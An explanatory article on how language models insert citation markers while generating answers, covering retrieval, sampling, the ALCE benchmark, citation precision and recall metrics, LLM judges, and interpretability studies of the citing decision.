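# Citing While Writing: How Language Models Emit Citations During Generation, and the Trade-off Between Precision and Coverage

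## What it means for a model to cite while it writes

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Many chatbots and AI search tools, which run on such models, put numbered markers after the sentences of an answer. Each marker points to a document where the reader can check the statement. The markers matter because language models produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Without a source, a reader must either trust the statement or research it from scratch.

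Systems produce citation markers in two main ways. In generation-time citation, the model writes the answer and its markers together in one pass. In post-hoc citation, the model writes the answer first, and a later pass attaches or checks the citations. The two methods differ in how much of the answer exists when the system picks a source.

### Tokens, and writing from left to right

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons for not using whole words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, and in any language new words keep appearing as one collects more text, so a fixed word list would always miss some. A model that uses pieces of words can combine them to spell a word that wasn't in its training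 text. Punctuation generally counts separately, which matters here because a citation marker is mostly punctuation. The model behind GopherCite, an early citing system from DeepMind, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that averaged about four letters each, according to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022).

To write, the model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

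p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A later draft of the same textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

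Always taking the most probable token gives dull and repetitive prose, so most systems sample. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. At τ = 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Because of sampling, the same question with the same sources can produce an answer with different citations on a second run.

In this procedure, the model generates each token based only on the text before it and never goes back to revise that text.

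### Retrieval: putting numbered sources in front of the model

A model can cite documents by number only if its input contains numbered documents. Retrieval is the search step that finds documents and puts them there. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version they built for ALCE, a benchmark, or standard test, of how well models cite. They cut a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each question, a separate search model ranked the passages by how closely they matched the question, and the top few went into the language model's input, each with a number and a title.

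They chose 100-word passages partly because a person can check one quickly, whereas Bing Chat at the time cited entire web pages. They also had limited space, because the version of ChatGPT in most of their experiments could take in about 4,000 tokens, which left room for five passages.

Retrieval limits which facts a model can cite. For the ALCE questions drawn from the ASQA dataset, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the short answers that a full response should include, while the top 100 contained 78.4%. If a model given five passages writes a correct fact that none of them contains, it has no valid passage to cite for it.

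### One answer from start to finish

Gao and colleagues illustrate their setup with the ASQA question "When did the US break away from England?" Like all ASQA questions, it is ambiguous. The colonies declared independence in 1776, and Britain recognised it by treaty in 1783, so a good answer gives both dates.

The input to the model is one long string of text, in this order:

- An instruction to answer from the search results alone and to cite for every factual claim. It asks for one to three documents per sentence and, where several support the sentence, only as many as it needs.
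- Two worked examples of other questions with properly cited answers.
- Three numbered documents, titled "American Decolonization", "Decolonization" and "American Revolution".
- The question, and then the word "Answer" with a colon, which makes an answer the likeliest continuation.

*Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025), a later paper on keeping models faithful to their sources, prints full passages for the same question, although its five documents have somewhat different titles. One passage dates the declaration to July 2, 1776 and explains why Americans celebrate on July 4. The passage from "American Revolution" dates the Treaty of Paris to September 3, 1783. Another is about American troops leaving Saudi Arabia, presumably because the search model matched "withdrawal" with "break away". Irrelevant passages like this are normal, and ALCE's instruction includes a warning about them.

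In the short form of the answer that Gao and colleagues give, the first sentence is "The US declared independence on July 2, 1776". The model writes it token by token, and the passages in its input make "July" and "1776" likely at the right points. After "1776", the model can either end the sentence with a full stop or begin a citation marker with a space and an opening bracket.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, isolated this fork in a smaller case. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a single document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for the capital of Uganda. At the point where the answer was complete, they compared the model's score for the token " [" with its score for the token ".". In that setting, whether to cite comes down to which of two punctuation marks scores higher, and by how much.

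Under the softmax formula, the probability of the bracket divided by the probability of the full stop equals exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference between their scores and τ is the temperature. If the bracket's score is higher by 1, the bracket is about 2.7 times as likely as the full stop at temperature 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5, the setting Gao and colleagues used for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even at 0.5, sampling between the two would produce the full stop roughly one time in eight, and the sentence would end without a citation although the bracket had the higher score.

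In the example, the model chooses the opening bracket. It then has to produce a number, and it writes 1, followed by a closing bracket. Given the same choice again, it opens a second marker, so the sentence ends in `[1][2]` and a full stop. (The number of tokens this takes depends on the vocabulary, since some vocabularies have single tokens for combinations of brackets.) The model produces the second sentence in the same way, writing "The Treaty of Paris was later signed on September 3, 1783", then `[3]`, a full stop, and the token that ends the answer.

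Write s₁ and s₂ for the two sentences, c₁ and c₂ for their markers, q for the question and D for the documents. The probability of the whole answer is then a product of four terms:

P(s₁ | q, D) × P(c₁ | s₁, q, D) × P(s₂ | s₁, c₁, q, D) × P(c₂ | s₁, c₁, s₂, q, D)

Menick and colleagues write the same kind of factorisation for a single claim and the quotation that backs it. In the second term, the first markers depend on the first sentence, the question and the documents, but not on s₂. The words of each sentence also come before its markers, so the model picks a source for a sentence it has already written.

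The model's output is still plain text. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, finds the bracketed numbers, looks each one up in the list of retrieved documents, and replaces it with a link. GopherCite used a more elaborate template, with special symbols around the claim, the document title and the quotation, so that a program could split the string and display the parts separately. Looking up a number checks only that the document exists, so the link would still have worked if the model had written `[2]` instead of `[3]` after the Treaty of Paris.

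### Citing afterwards, and citing from memory

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, define the two approaches by when the citing happens, which determines what information each can use. A model citing at generation time has the question, the retrieved documents and the answer up to the current token. It doesn't have the rest of the answer, so it cannot consider whether a later sentence might need a source more, or go back at the end to add a missing citation. A post-hoc pass has the complete draft, so it can go through and compare all the sentences, and run a new search using a sentence's own wording. But it has no record of where the draft came from. If the model wrote "July 2, 1776" from memory, the second pass can only look for a passage that agrees, and there may not be one. Gao and colleagues saw this problem when they had ChatGPT answer without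 documents and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The sentences were often correct but didn't resemble anything the search had found.

The literature often sorts methods by when they retrieve sources rather than when they add citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, distinguishes systems that retrieve before writing (58% of the work that uses external sources) from systems that write first and retrieve afterwards (18%). In a further 20%, the user supplies the documents, and in 4%, the model calls for a search partway through its answer. The two ways of sorting overlap but don't always match. For example, a system that retrieves documents, writes a draft from them without citation markers, and adds the markers in a second pass is using post-hoc citation, even though it retrieved first.

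Both approaches differ from citing from memory. A model asked for references with no documents in its input writes them as it writes any other text, by generating likely tokens. The surname, title and year will be plausible, but nothing in the process ties them to a work that exists. Van Dort and Heuss mention a lawyer relying on a fabricated case citation as an example of the harm. When the model is given numbered documents, even a wrong marker leads to a real passage, and a reader who opens it can see that it does not support the sentence. Schreieder and colleagues call citing from memory "parametric", after the parameters in which a model stores what it learned in training. They found only 25 papers on it, compared with 126 on citing external sources.

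### From WebGPT to two named paradigms

Large laboratories built the first prominent systems by training models specially for the task. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned to write its own search queries over several rounds, collect short extracts, and write an answer from them with references. GopherCite (2022) sent the user's question directly to Google Search and gave the model long stretches of the resulting pages. The model then wrote a claim followed by a word-for-word quotation, which a constraint on the output kept exact. Menick and colleagues trained it on answers that human raters had approved, and then by reinforcement learning on the raters' preferences. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

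By 2023 Bing Chat and Perplexity were giving the public answers with references to web pages, but outside researchers had little way to compare methods. The earlier systems ran on commercial search engines and closed models, and testing them required paid human judges. ALCE was an attempt to make comparison easier, with 3,000 questions from three datasets, fixed collections of passages to search, and automatic scoring. Gao and colleagues also showed that a general-purpose model could cite tolerably well from an instruction and two examples, with no special training. They used the same format as the example above, in which the model receives numbered passages and cites them with bracketed numbers.

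Citing after writing is just as old. Gao and colleagues list work from 2022 and 2023 that generates text first and then looks for documents to check and revise it against, and Schreieder and colleagues trace the terms "post-generation" and "post-hoc" to papers from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Saxena and colleagues introduced the labels G-Cite for generation-time citation and P-Cite for post-hoc citation, and tested methods of both kinds on the same four datasets. They recommended post-hoc citation as the default in high-stakes fields, and generation-time citation for narrower jobs such as strictly checking individual claims.

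That recommendation rests on a general claim that a model that cites while it writes is precise, meaning its citations tend to be right, but leaves much uncited. "Uncited" can mean that a claim has no source, as would happen if the model had ended its second sentence without `[3]`. It can also mean that a source listed in the reference answer is missing even though every claim has a citation, as would happen if the model had written only `[1]` after the first sentence.

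## How precision, recall and coverage are counted

Researchers use four fractions to describe how well an answer cites its sources. Two of them depend on whether a document supports a claim, and the rules for deciding this differ considerably between studies.

### Four measures on one answer

- Citation rate = claims with at least one citation / all claims
- Citation recall = claims that their cited documents, taken together, fully support / all claims
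- Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations
- Source coverage = documents on a reference list that the answer cites / all documents on the list

The reference list contains the sources in a reference answer to the same question.

Suppose a model receives ten numbered documents about an invented bridge and writes five claims with six citations:

| | Claim | Documents cited | Contents of the cited documents |
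|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1932. | 1 | The opening year |
| 2 | It is 640 metres long. | 2 | The length |
| 3 | It was the country's first welded bridge, and a storm closed it for a month in 1951. | 3 and 4 | Both describe the storm closure; neither mentions welding |
| 4 | Engineers replaced the deck in 1998 for £9 million. | 5 and 6 | Document 5 gives the year and the cost; document 6 gives only the year |
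| 5 | The original deck therefore lasted 66 years. | none | |

Four of the five claims have a citation, so the citation rate is 80%. The cited documents fully support claims 1, 2 and 4, so citation recall is 60%.

Precision depends on whether partial support counts. Documents 1, 2 and 5 fully support the claims they are cited for, while documents 3, 4 and 6 partly support theirs. Precision is 3/6, or 50%, if only full support counts, and 6/6, or 100%, if partial support is enough.

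Suppose the reference answer cites documents 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The model cited two of those five, so its source coverage is 40%. This measure does not consider which claim a citation follows. Document 4 counts although it supports only half of claim 3, while document 5 does not count, although it supports all of claim 4, because it is not in the reference answer. *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025), a test of how well models write introductions to machine-learning papers, compared overlap with a reference list against a language model's ratings of citation quality. On about 80 samples the rank correlation was −0.19, so the two measures were almost unrelated. The paper attributes this to overlap penalising valid citations that are not on the list. Confusingly, it calls its overlap measure "citation recall".

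By the definitions above, recall cannot exceed the citation rate, because a claim without a citation has nothing to support it. Low recall can result from bad sources as well as missing citations. A model with 60% recall could have cited every claim but chosen bad sources for two in five, or cited only three in five and chosen good sources each time. Dividing recall by the citation rate distinguishes these cases, because it gives the share of cited claims that have full support. For the bridge answer, this is 60/80, or 75%. Precision ignores uncited claims, so an answer with one good citation followed by twenty uncited claims has a precision of 100%.

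Many studies combine precision P and recall R into a single number, citation F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With strict precision, the bridge answer has an F1 of about 55%. F1 is useful for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether precision or recall is low.

### Human raters, and the 2023 audit of search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) wrote rules for human raters that later automatic scorers adapted. They scored whole sentences because "claim" has no clear linguistic definition. Raters first remove sentences that need no source, such as questions to the user or the system's remarks about itself. They keep every statement about the outside world, however obvious.

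The rater then marks each citation as giving full, partial or no support, and says whether a sentence's citations together support all of it. Precision is (T_fs + T_ps)/N, where N is the number of citations and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that give partial support in sentences where no single citation supports the whole sentence but the citations together do. The paper's example is a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each benefit. Both citations count, because a system shouldn't lose marks for combining sources.

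In the bridge answer, documents 3 and 4 fail this test because even together they leave out the welding. Document 6 fails because document 5 is enough without it. Precision is therefore 50%.

Using these rules, 34 raters assessed the responses of four search engines to 1,450 queries in early 2023. On average, 51.5% of sentences had full support, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. All four engines had higher precision than recall. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, with a recall of 58.7%. Perplexity and NeevaAI both had about 72% precision and 68% recall. YouChat had a precision of 63.6% and a recall of only 11.1%.

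Some of that precision came from copying. Engines that stayed closer to the cited page's wording had higher precision, and Bing Chat copied most. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated material about biological evolution and cited it accurately. Raters found the more precise engines less useful (r = −0.96), although a correlation across four engines is weak evidence.

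### ALCE: scoring with an entailment model

The ALCE benchmark replaces human raters with an entailment model, a program that checks whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that outputs 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis and 0 otherwise, with no separate output for partial support.

Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for its verdict. The procedure is:

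1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence, join all the passages that it cites into one text, with their titles.
3. Give the sentence a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(joined passages, sentence) = 1. Otherwise give it 0.
4. Call a citation irrelevant if its passage alone does not imply the sentence and the remaining cited passages still do.
5. Give a citation a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise give it 0.
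6. Average recall over sentences and precision over citations.

Step 5 requires the sentence to have a recall of 1 because step 4 can't detect irrelevant citations in a sentence that lacks full support. Step 4 removes a citation and checks whether the remaining ones still support the sentence. Suppose claim 2 of the bridge answer cited only a document about a different bridge. That document does not imply the claim, but no remaining passage does either, so step 4 would not mark it as irrelevant. Without the recall condition, the citation would count as precise.

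Under this condition, when a sentence is not fully supported, all of its citations score zero, including the good ones. In the bridge answer, documents 3 and 4 score zero because nothing supports the welding in claim 3. Document 6 is irrelevant under step 4. If the entailment model makes no mistakes, ALCE gives a recall of 60% and a precision of 50%.

The condition also ties the two measures together. If no sentence in an answer has more than one citation, a citation scores 1 exactly when its sentence does, and so

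recall = precision × citation rate

In that case, ALCE precision can exceed recall only because some sentences have no citation. Consistent with this, recall and precision were identical on each of the three datasets (26.7%, 10.0% and 15.5%) when Gao and colleagues added one citation to each sentence of ChatGPT's answers after generation.

A system can also get nearly perfect citation scores without giving useful answers. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. On ASQA, citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the facts they should have, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore also measures correctness and fluency.

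To validate the scorer, Gao and colleagues had human raters judge the output of three systems on 100 questions from each of two datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Taking the raters as correct, ALCE was right about 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. The irrelevance test was weaker, since raters agreed with only 66.1% of the citations it called irrelevant. The human precision score also required a recall of 1, so the agreement shows that the program applies this rule fairly well, but not that the rule is a good one.

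ALCE's rule is questionable because it can lower precision when a system adds a relevant source. If the sentence about cycling had a third citation, to a second page about cholesterol, either cholesterol page could be removed, because the other covers the same point, and neither supports the whole sentence alone. ALCE therefore counts both as irrelevant, and precision for the sentence falls from 2/2 to 1/3. By Liu and colleagues' rule, all three citations count as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly penalises this kind of partial support, and say that no model available to them could reliably detect it.

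Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, changed the test for precision. They accept a citation if it supports the sentence alone, or if some set of the other citations supports the sentence only when it is added. They scored the same answers under the old and new rules. On ELI5, a dataset of questions that ask for explanations, precision rose from 24.9% to 47.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 46.5% to 52.9% for Llama 3 8B, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 21.6 percentage points to 5.7.

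Their revision of recall is less convincing. They leave an uncited sentence out of the average if the supplied documents, taken together, do not support it. They intended this to exempt common knowledge and transitions such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects". But the documents don't support invented facts either, so a model also escapes the penalty when it leaves an invented fact uncited.

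### A language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can recognise partial support if the instructions describe it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge for answers about long documents, in which the citations point to individual sentences or short runs of sentences. Their procedure has no counterpart to ALCE's step 5:

1. If a statement has citations, join the cited snippets and ask the judge whether they support it fully (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The average over statements is recall.
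2. If a statement has no citation, show the judge the whole response and ask whether the statement needs one. An introduction, a transition, a summary or an inference from earlier parts of the response does not, and gets 1 point. Any other uncited statement gets 0.
3. For precision, show the judge each cited snippet separately. It gets 1 point if it supports some key points of the statement, and 0 otherwise.

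Partial support therefore counts fully towards precision and half towards recall. The judge's instructions are a little unclear about where "partial" begins. They require support for more than half of the content, but their example is a statement with two key points, only one of which the snippet supports.

For the bridge answer, claims 1, 2 and 4 get 1 point each, and claim 3 gets 0.5. Claim 5 has no citation, but the judge excuses it because it is an inference from the dates in claims 1 and 4, so it also gets 1 point. Recall is 4.5/5, or 90%. Every cited document supports at least part of its claim, so precision is 100%. Excused statements count as full points in the average, so adding introductions and summaries can raise a response's recall. If claim 5 were left out of the count, recall would be 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

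This answer's recall is higher than its precision under ALCE's rules (60% and 50%) but lower under Zhang and colleagues' rules (90% and 100%). Both scorers read the documents correctly, so the difference comes entirely from the rules.

The same thing happens with real answers. Zhang and colleagues took 150 responses from GLM-4, a large commercial model, and from LongCite-8B and LongCite-9B, two smaller models they had trained to cite. They scored the responses by hand, using the same rules as the GPT-4o judge, and then with GPT-4o and with ALCE. Each pair in the table gives recall, then precision, in per cent.

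| Model | Human raters | GPT-4o | ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 61.2 / 67.5 | 47.6 / 53.9 | 46.1 / 29.1 |
| LongCite-8B | 79.6 / 88.9 | 62.0 / 79.7 | 59.6 / 39.5 |
| LongCite-9B | 72.8 / 84.2 | 57.6 / 78.1 | 64.2 / 45.1 |

LongCite-8B is more precise than complete by the human scores, which might suggest that it should cite more. Its ALCE scores show much lower precision than completeness, so a reader using them might conclude that it should cite more carefully. LongCite-9B also scores higher than LongCite-8B under ALCE, but lower with the human raters and GPT-4o.

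ALCE's precision is strangely low here, even allowing for its strictness. One would expect it to exceed recall, because a sentence that passes ALCE's recall test nearly always has at least one citation that passes the precision test, and these responses contained fewer citations (909) than statements (1,064). Zhang and colleagues may have kept their own exemption for transitions and summaries when they computed ALCE recall, which would raise recall and leave precision unchanged. If so, mixing the two sets of rules is part of the reason precision fell below recall.

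Statement by statement, GPT-4o matched the human raters on 75.0% of recall decisions and 88.8% of precision decisions. Agreement on recall rose to 80.2% when Zhang and colleagues counted partial support as no support. ALCE matched the raters on 64.7% of recall decisions and 47.4% of precision decisions, with kappas of 0.247 and 0.146. These results are much worse than those in ALCE's own validation, and a difference in human scoring probably explains a good part of the drop. Gao and colleagues gave a partly supporting citation credit only if its sentence had full support, whereas Zhang and colleagues always gave it credit. The material was also harder to judge, because a snippet cut from a long document often contains "he" or "our method" without showing what the words refer to. Zhang and colleagues blame such pronouns for GPT-4o scoring lower than the human raters did.

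### Newer judges, and how far they agree

Language models are now the usual judges, but papers still differ in how they treat partial support. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) uses a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters and counts partial support as no support when scoring recall. The model's citation F1 exactly matched the human annotators' for 81.0% of 200 statements, with a kappa of 0.706. The annotators were the paper's authors, who presumably shared an understanding of the rules that outside raters would lack.

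ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write long research reports, defines precision as the share of citations that fully or partially support their claims, and recall as the share of claims with full support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares the benchmark's judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with experts who assessed the same claims. The judge and the experts agreed 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts, whereas GPT-4o had been harsher than Zhang and colleagues' raters, so readers cannot apply a standard correction to a judge's scores. When a source's text is unavailable and the system supplies only its title, the benchmark allows the judge to award half credit based on the title.

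Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic scorers on identical outputs from systems that summarise scientific papers. The scorers marked between about 3% and about 18% of citations as unsupported. To see why they differed, the researchers tested them on 208 claim-and-passage pairs from SciFact, a dataset in which people labelled whether each passage supports its claim. The most lenient scorer, AttrScore-3B, accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest, the entailment model DeBERTa-NLI, accepted only 25% of the supported claims and rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o was closer to the strict end, accepting 46% of the supported claims and rejecting 92% of the unsupported ones.

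Error rates like these can swamp the thing being measured. If a share p of citations truly support their claims, and a scorer accepts a share r of the good ones and rejects a share s of the bad ones, the precision it reports will be

p·r + (1 − p)(1 − s)

If true precision were 90% and the scorers made errors at their SciFact rates, AttrScore-3B would report a precision of about 86% and DeBERTa-NLI about 23%. The scorers' results differed far less on the real outputs, so those citations must have been easier to judge than the SciFact pairs. Goo and colleagues attribute most of the extra flags to strict scorers rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the SciFact figures how many of the flags were mistakes.

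The scorers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences and found that one scorer accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. Two studies that use different scorers can therefore report the same precision while counting different citations as wrong. The choice of scorer matters even more when developers use its output as a training reward.

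### What "high precision, low coverage" leaves open

The bridge answer has a precision of 50% or 100%, depending on the rule for partial support. Its "coverage" could be 80% (citation rate), 60% (recall by ALCE's rules), 90% (recall by Zhang and colleagues' rules) or 40% (source coverage). One study could accurately report 100% precision and 40% coverage for this answer, and another 50% precision and 90% coverage. The claim that generation-time citation gives high precision and low coverage has no definite meaning unless the person making it names both measures and defines support. This also applies to the 2025 comparison by Saxena and colleagues, whose "coverage" figures are unusual.

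Low scores on these measures also need different responses. A low citation rate means the model leaves claims without citations. If the rate is high but recall is low, the model is citing sources that don't adequately support its claims, and asking it to cite more often won't help. Low source coverage may not be a fault if the answer supports every claim with good documents that the reference answer didn't use.

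## How the model decides to cite and which source it picks

At the end of a claim, the model decides whether to open a citation marker and, if so, which document's number to write inside it.

Write x for everything in front of the model at that point: the instruction, the question, the documents, and the answer up to the last word of the claim. The probability that the model opens a marker and cites document k is

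P(open, k | x) = P(open | x) × P(k | open, x)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes an opening bracket, and the second is the probability that it writes the number k once it has written the bracket.

The probability that the model opens a citation marker affects recall, and the probability that it then writes the right source number affects both recall and precision. Suppose a model writes 100 claims with at most one citation each, opens a marker with probability 0.7, and then writes the right number with probability 0.9. On average it produces 70 citations, of which 63 are right, so the citation rate is 70%, precision is 90% and recall is 63%. If the probability of opening a marker rose to 0.95 and the other stayed the same, recall would rise to about 86% with no loss of precision. But the extra markers might go on claims that the documents support less well, which would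 lower the probability of writing the right number.

Whether the model cites and which source it picks can both depend on anything in x. Once it opens a bracket, it can hardly continue with anything but a document's number, so it will cite some document even for a fact it has just written from memory. Any check on whether the documents support the claim therefore has to happen before the bracket.

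### Finding the parts of a model that affect the bracket

Van Dort and Heuss studied the first choice by looking inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in their Uganda example. They built pairs of prompts from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same instruction, which is to cite the document if it is relevant and otherwise to answer from the model's own knowledge without a citation. One prompt contains a sentence that answers the question, and the other contains an irrelevant sentence of the same form, with names of the same length in tokens.

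The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, then the MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the score of each possible next token.

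Activation patching is a way to find out which components matter for a behaviour. It works by transplanting numbers from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the relevant document and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the prompt with the irrelevant document. In both runs, record the score of the opening bracket minus the score of the full stop.
3. Run the irrelevant prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the value saved in step 1. The later layers then compute from the new value.
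4. Record the difference between the two scores again.

The result is a normalized score:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

If the difference is +4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after the patch, the score is 2/8, or 0.25, which means that one component has recovered a quarter of the gap. The matched sentence lengths make patching possible because each position in one prompt corresponds to the same position in the other.

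In "denoising", researchers put values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one to find components that can cause a citation. In "noising", they do the reverse and measure how much of the citing disappears, which shows which components the model needs in order to cite.

### An entity match followed by several checks

Van Dort and Heuss found the earliest effect in the MLP of the first layer, at the word "Uganda" in the document. Later components pass the result on to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded the same in both prompts, yet replacing the numbers at that single position was enough to restore or break citing. Van Dort and Heuss infer that these numbers include a kind of flag marking Uganda as something the document also mentions.

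The signal then goes through a dense band of heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20. Some of these heads are individually critical. Corrupting head 8 in layer 15, for example, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. But no single head could do much to create a citation, and patches that helped typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the gap.

In the later layers, the signals come together at the last token of the answer. A few components there, such as the MLP in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 24, increase the bracket's score relative to the full stop's. The measurement records only the difference between the two scores, so it can't show whether these components raise the bracket's score or lower the full stop's.

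Citing is therefore easy to disrupt but hard to induce. This asymmetry fits a rule in which several conditions must all hold. Breaking one condition stops the citation, but in the irrelevant run most of the conditions fail at once, so repairing one restores little of the behaviour. If the components' effects added up instead, a head whose loss removed 60% of the behaviour should restore about 60% when patched back in. A rule that requires every condition would tend to err by leaving claims uncited.

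Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, which matters for whether a citation shows what the model used. They have good evidence that the name match plays a part, but weaker evidence that it is enough by itself. They drew the irrelevant sentences at random, and a random sentence would rarely mention Uganda. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but gives its population. If the model cited that document for the capital, the case that a name match is enough would be much stronger.

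### Turning citation up and down

If these components control citing, changing their strength should change how often the model cites. Van Dort and Heuss tested this by multiplying the components' outputs by a constant.

In cases where the model had failed to cite a relevant document, multiplying the outputs of components with a patching score above 0.10 by 1.2 produced the missing citation over 90% of the time, with a negligible effect on the answers. Using only components scoring above 0.20 required a larger multiplier to get close to the same result. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations (69%) and made the answers slightly less accurate. Thirteen cases are too few to put much weight on that percentage.

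They then applied a single multiplier across the whole PopQA set. Amplifying the components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and weakening them reduced both. The best compromise was a multiplier of 1.1. The components seem to control a general tendency to open a citation marker, and adjusting them does little to separate claims that need a citation from those that don't.

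The last test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Van Dort and Heuss counted an answer as correctly cited only if it cited all the required documents and no others. The unmodified model did this on 0.1% of 6,808 questions, and a multiplier of 1.2 raised the share to 2.4%. At 1.3, the number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124. These relative gains are large, but the model still failed on over 97% of the questions. Some failures were due to format, since the model sometimes wrote "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, which suggests that the components help the model read the documents as well as cite them.

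These results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the patching used short, clean examples. Each example had only one document, so these experiments don't show how a model chooses between sources. Patching also identifies components without showing which ones feed into which.

### Which claims seem to need a source

Whether a model opens a citation bracket may also depend on the kind of claim that comes before it. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed people and 11 models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Wikipedia's editors had tagged each of these sentences for a problem, such as vagueness or a missing source. People most often chose medical statements, and the stronger models showed a similar preference.

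The table gives the percentage of times that people and four of the models chose a sentence of each type.

| | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Contains a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7 | 61.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 48.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 70B | 74.8 | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral Small | 64.5 | 48.0 | 43.9 |

Nearly all the models chose the "citation needed" sentences more often than people did. Ando and Harada attribute this to the many examples of that tag in Wikipedia text used for training. Every model chose numbers and names less often than people did, though GPT-5 and Claude came close on numbers.

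Even the best model agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This score is hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. The models were also comparing finished sentences, which a model doesn't do while writing an answer, so their preferences may not carry over to the choice between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

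### From the open bracket to a number

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues measured the second factor directly in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024). They gave three models questions, each with ten numbered documents of which only one contained the answer, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each citation number it wrote. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4's average probability was 0.98 when it cited the right document and 0.90 to 0.92 when it cited a wrong one. The averages were about 0.91 and 0.80 for Llama 3 8B, and about 0.97 and 0.93 for Mistral 7B.

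So by the time the bracket is open, one number usually has nearly all the probability, even when it is wrong. Only about half of the citations from Mistral and Llama, and 64% of those from GPT-4, pointed to the document with the answer. Lowering the temperature would do little to fix such errors, because the wrong number is already the most likely.

The citation number may come from the model's attention. In *L-CiteEval*, a benchmark for citing within long documents, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on two datasets of questions that need several passages. For each answer, they counted the correct passages that the model cited and the correct passages that received the most attention as it wrote its citations. The correlation between the two counts was above 0.7 in every case.

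That result is consistent with the heads locating the evidence and the model writing the number of the passage they found. But with a correlation of 0.7, one count explains only about half of the variation in the other. Both counts could also rise together just because some questions have more correct passages to find. And Tang and colleagues didn't test whether changing the attention would change the citations.

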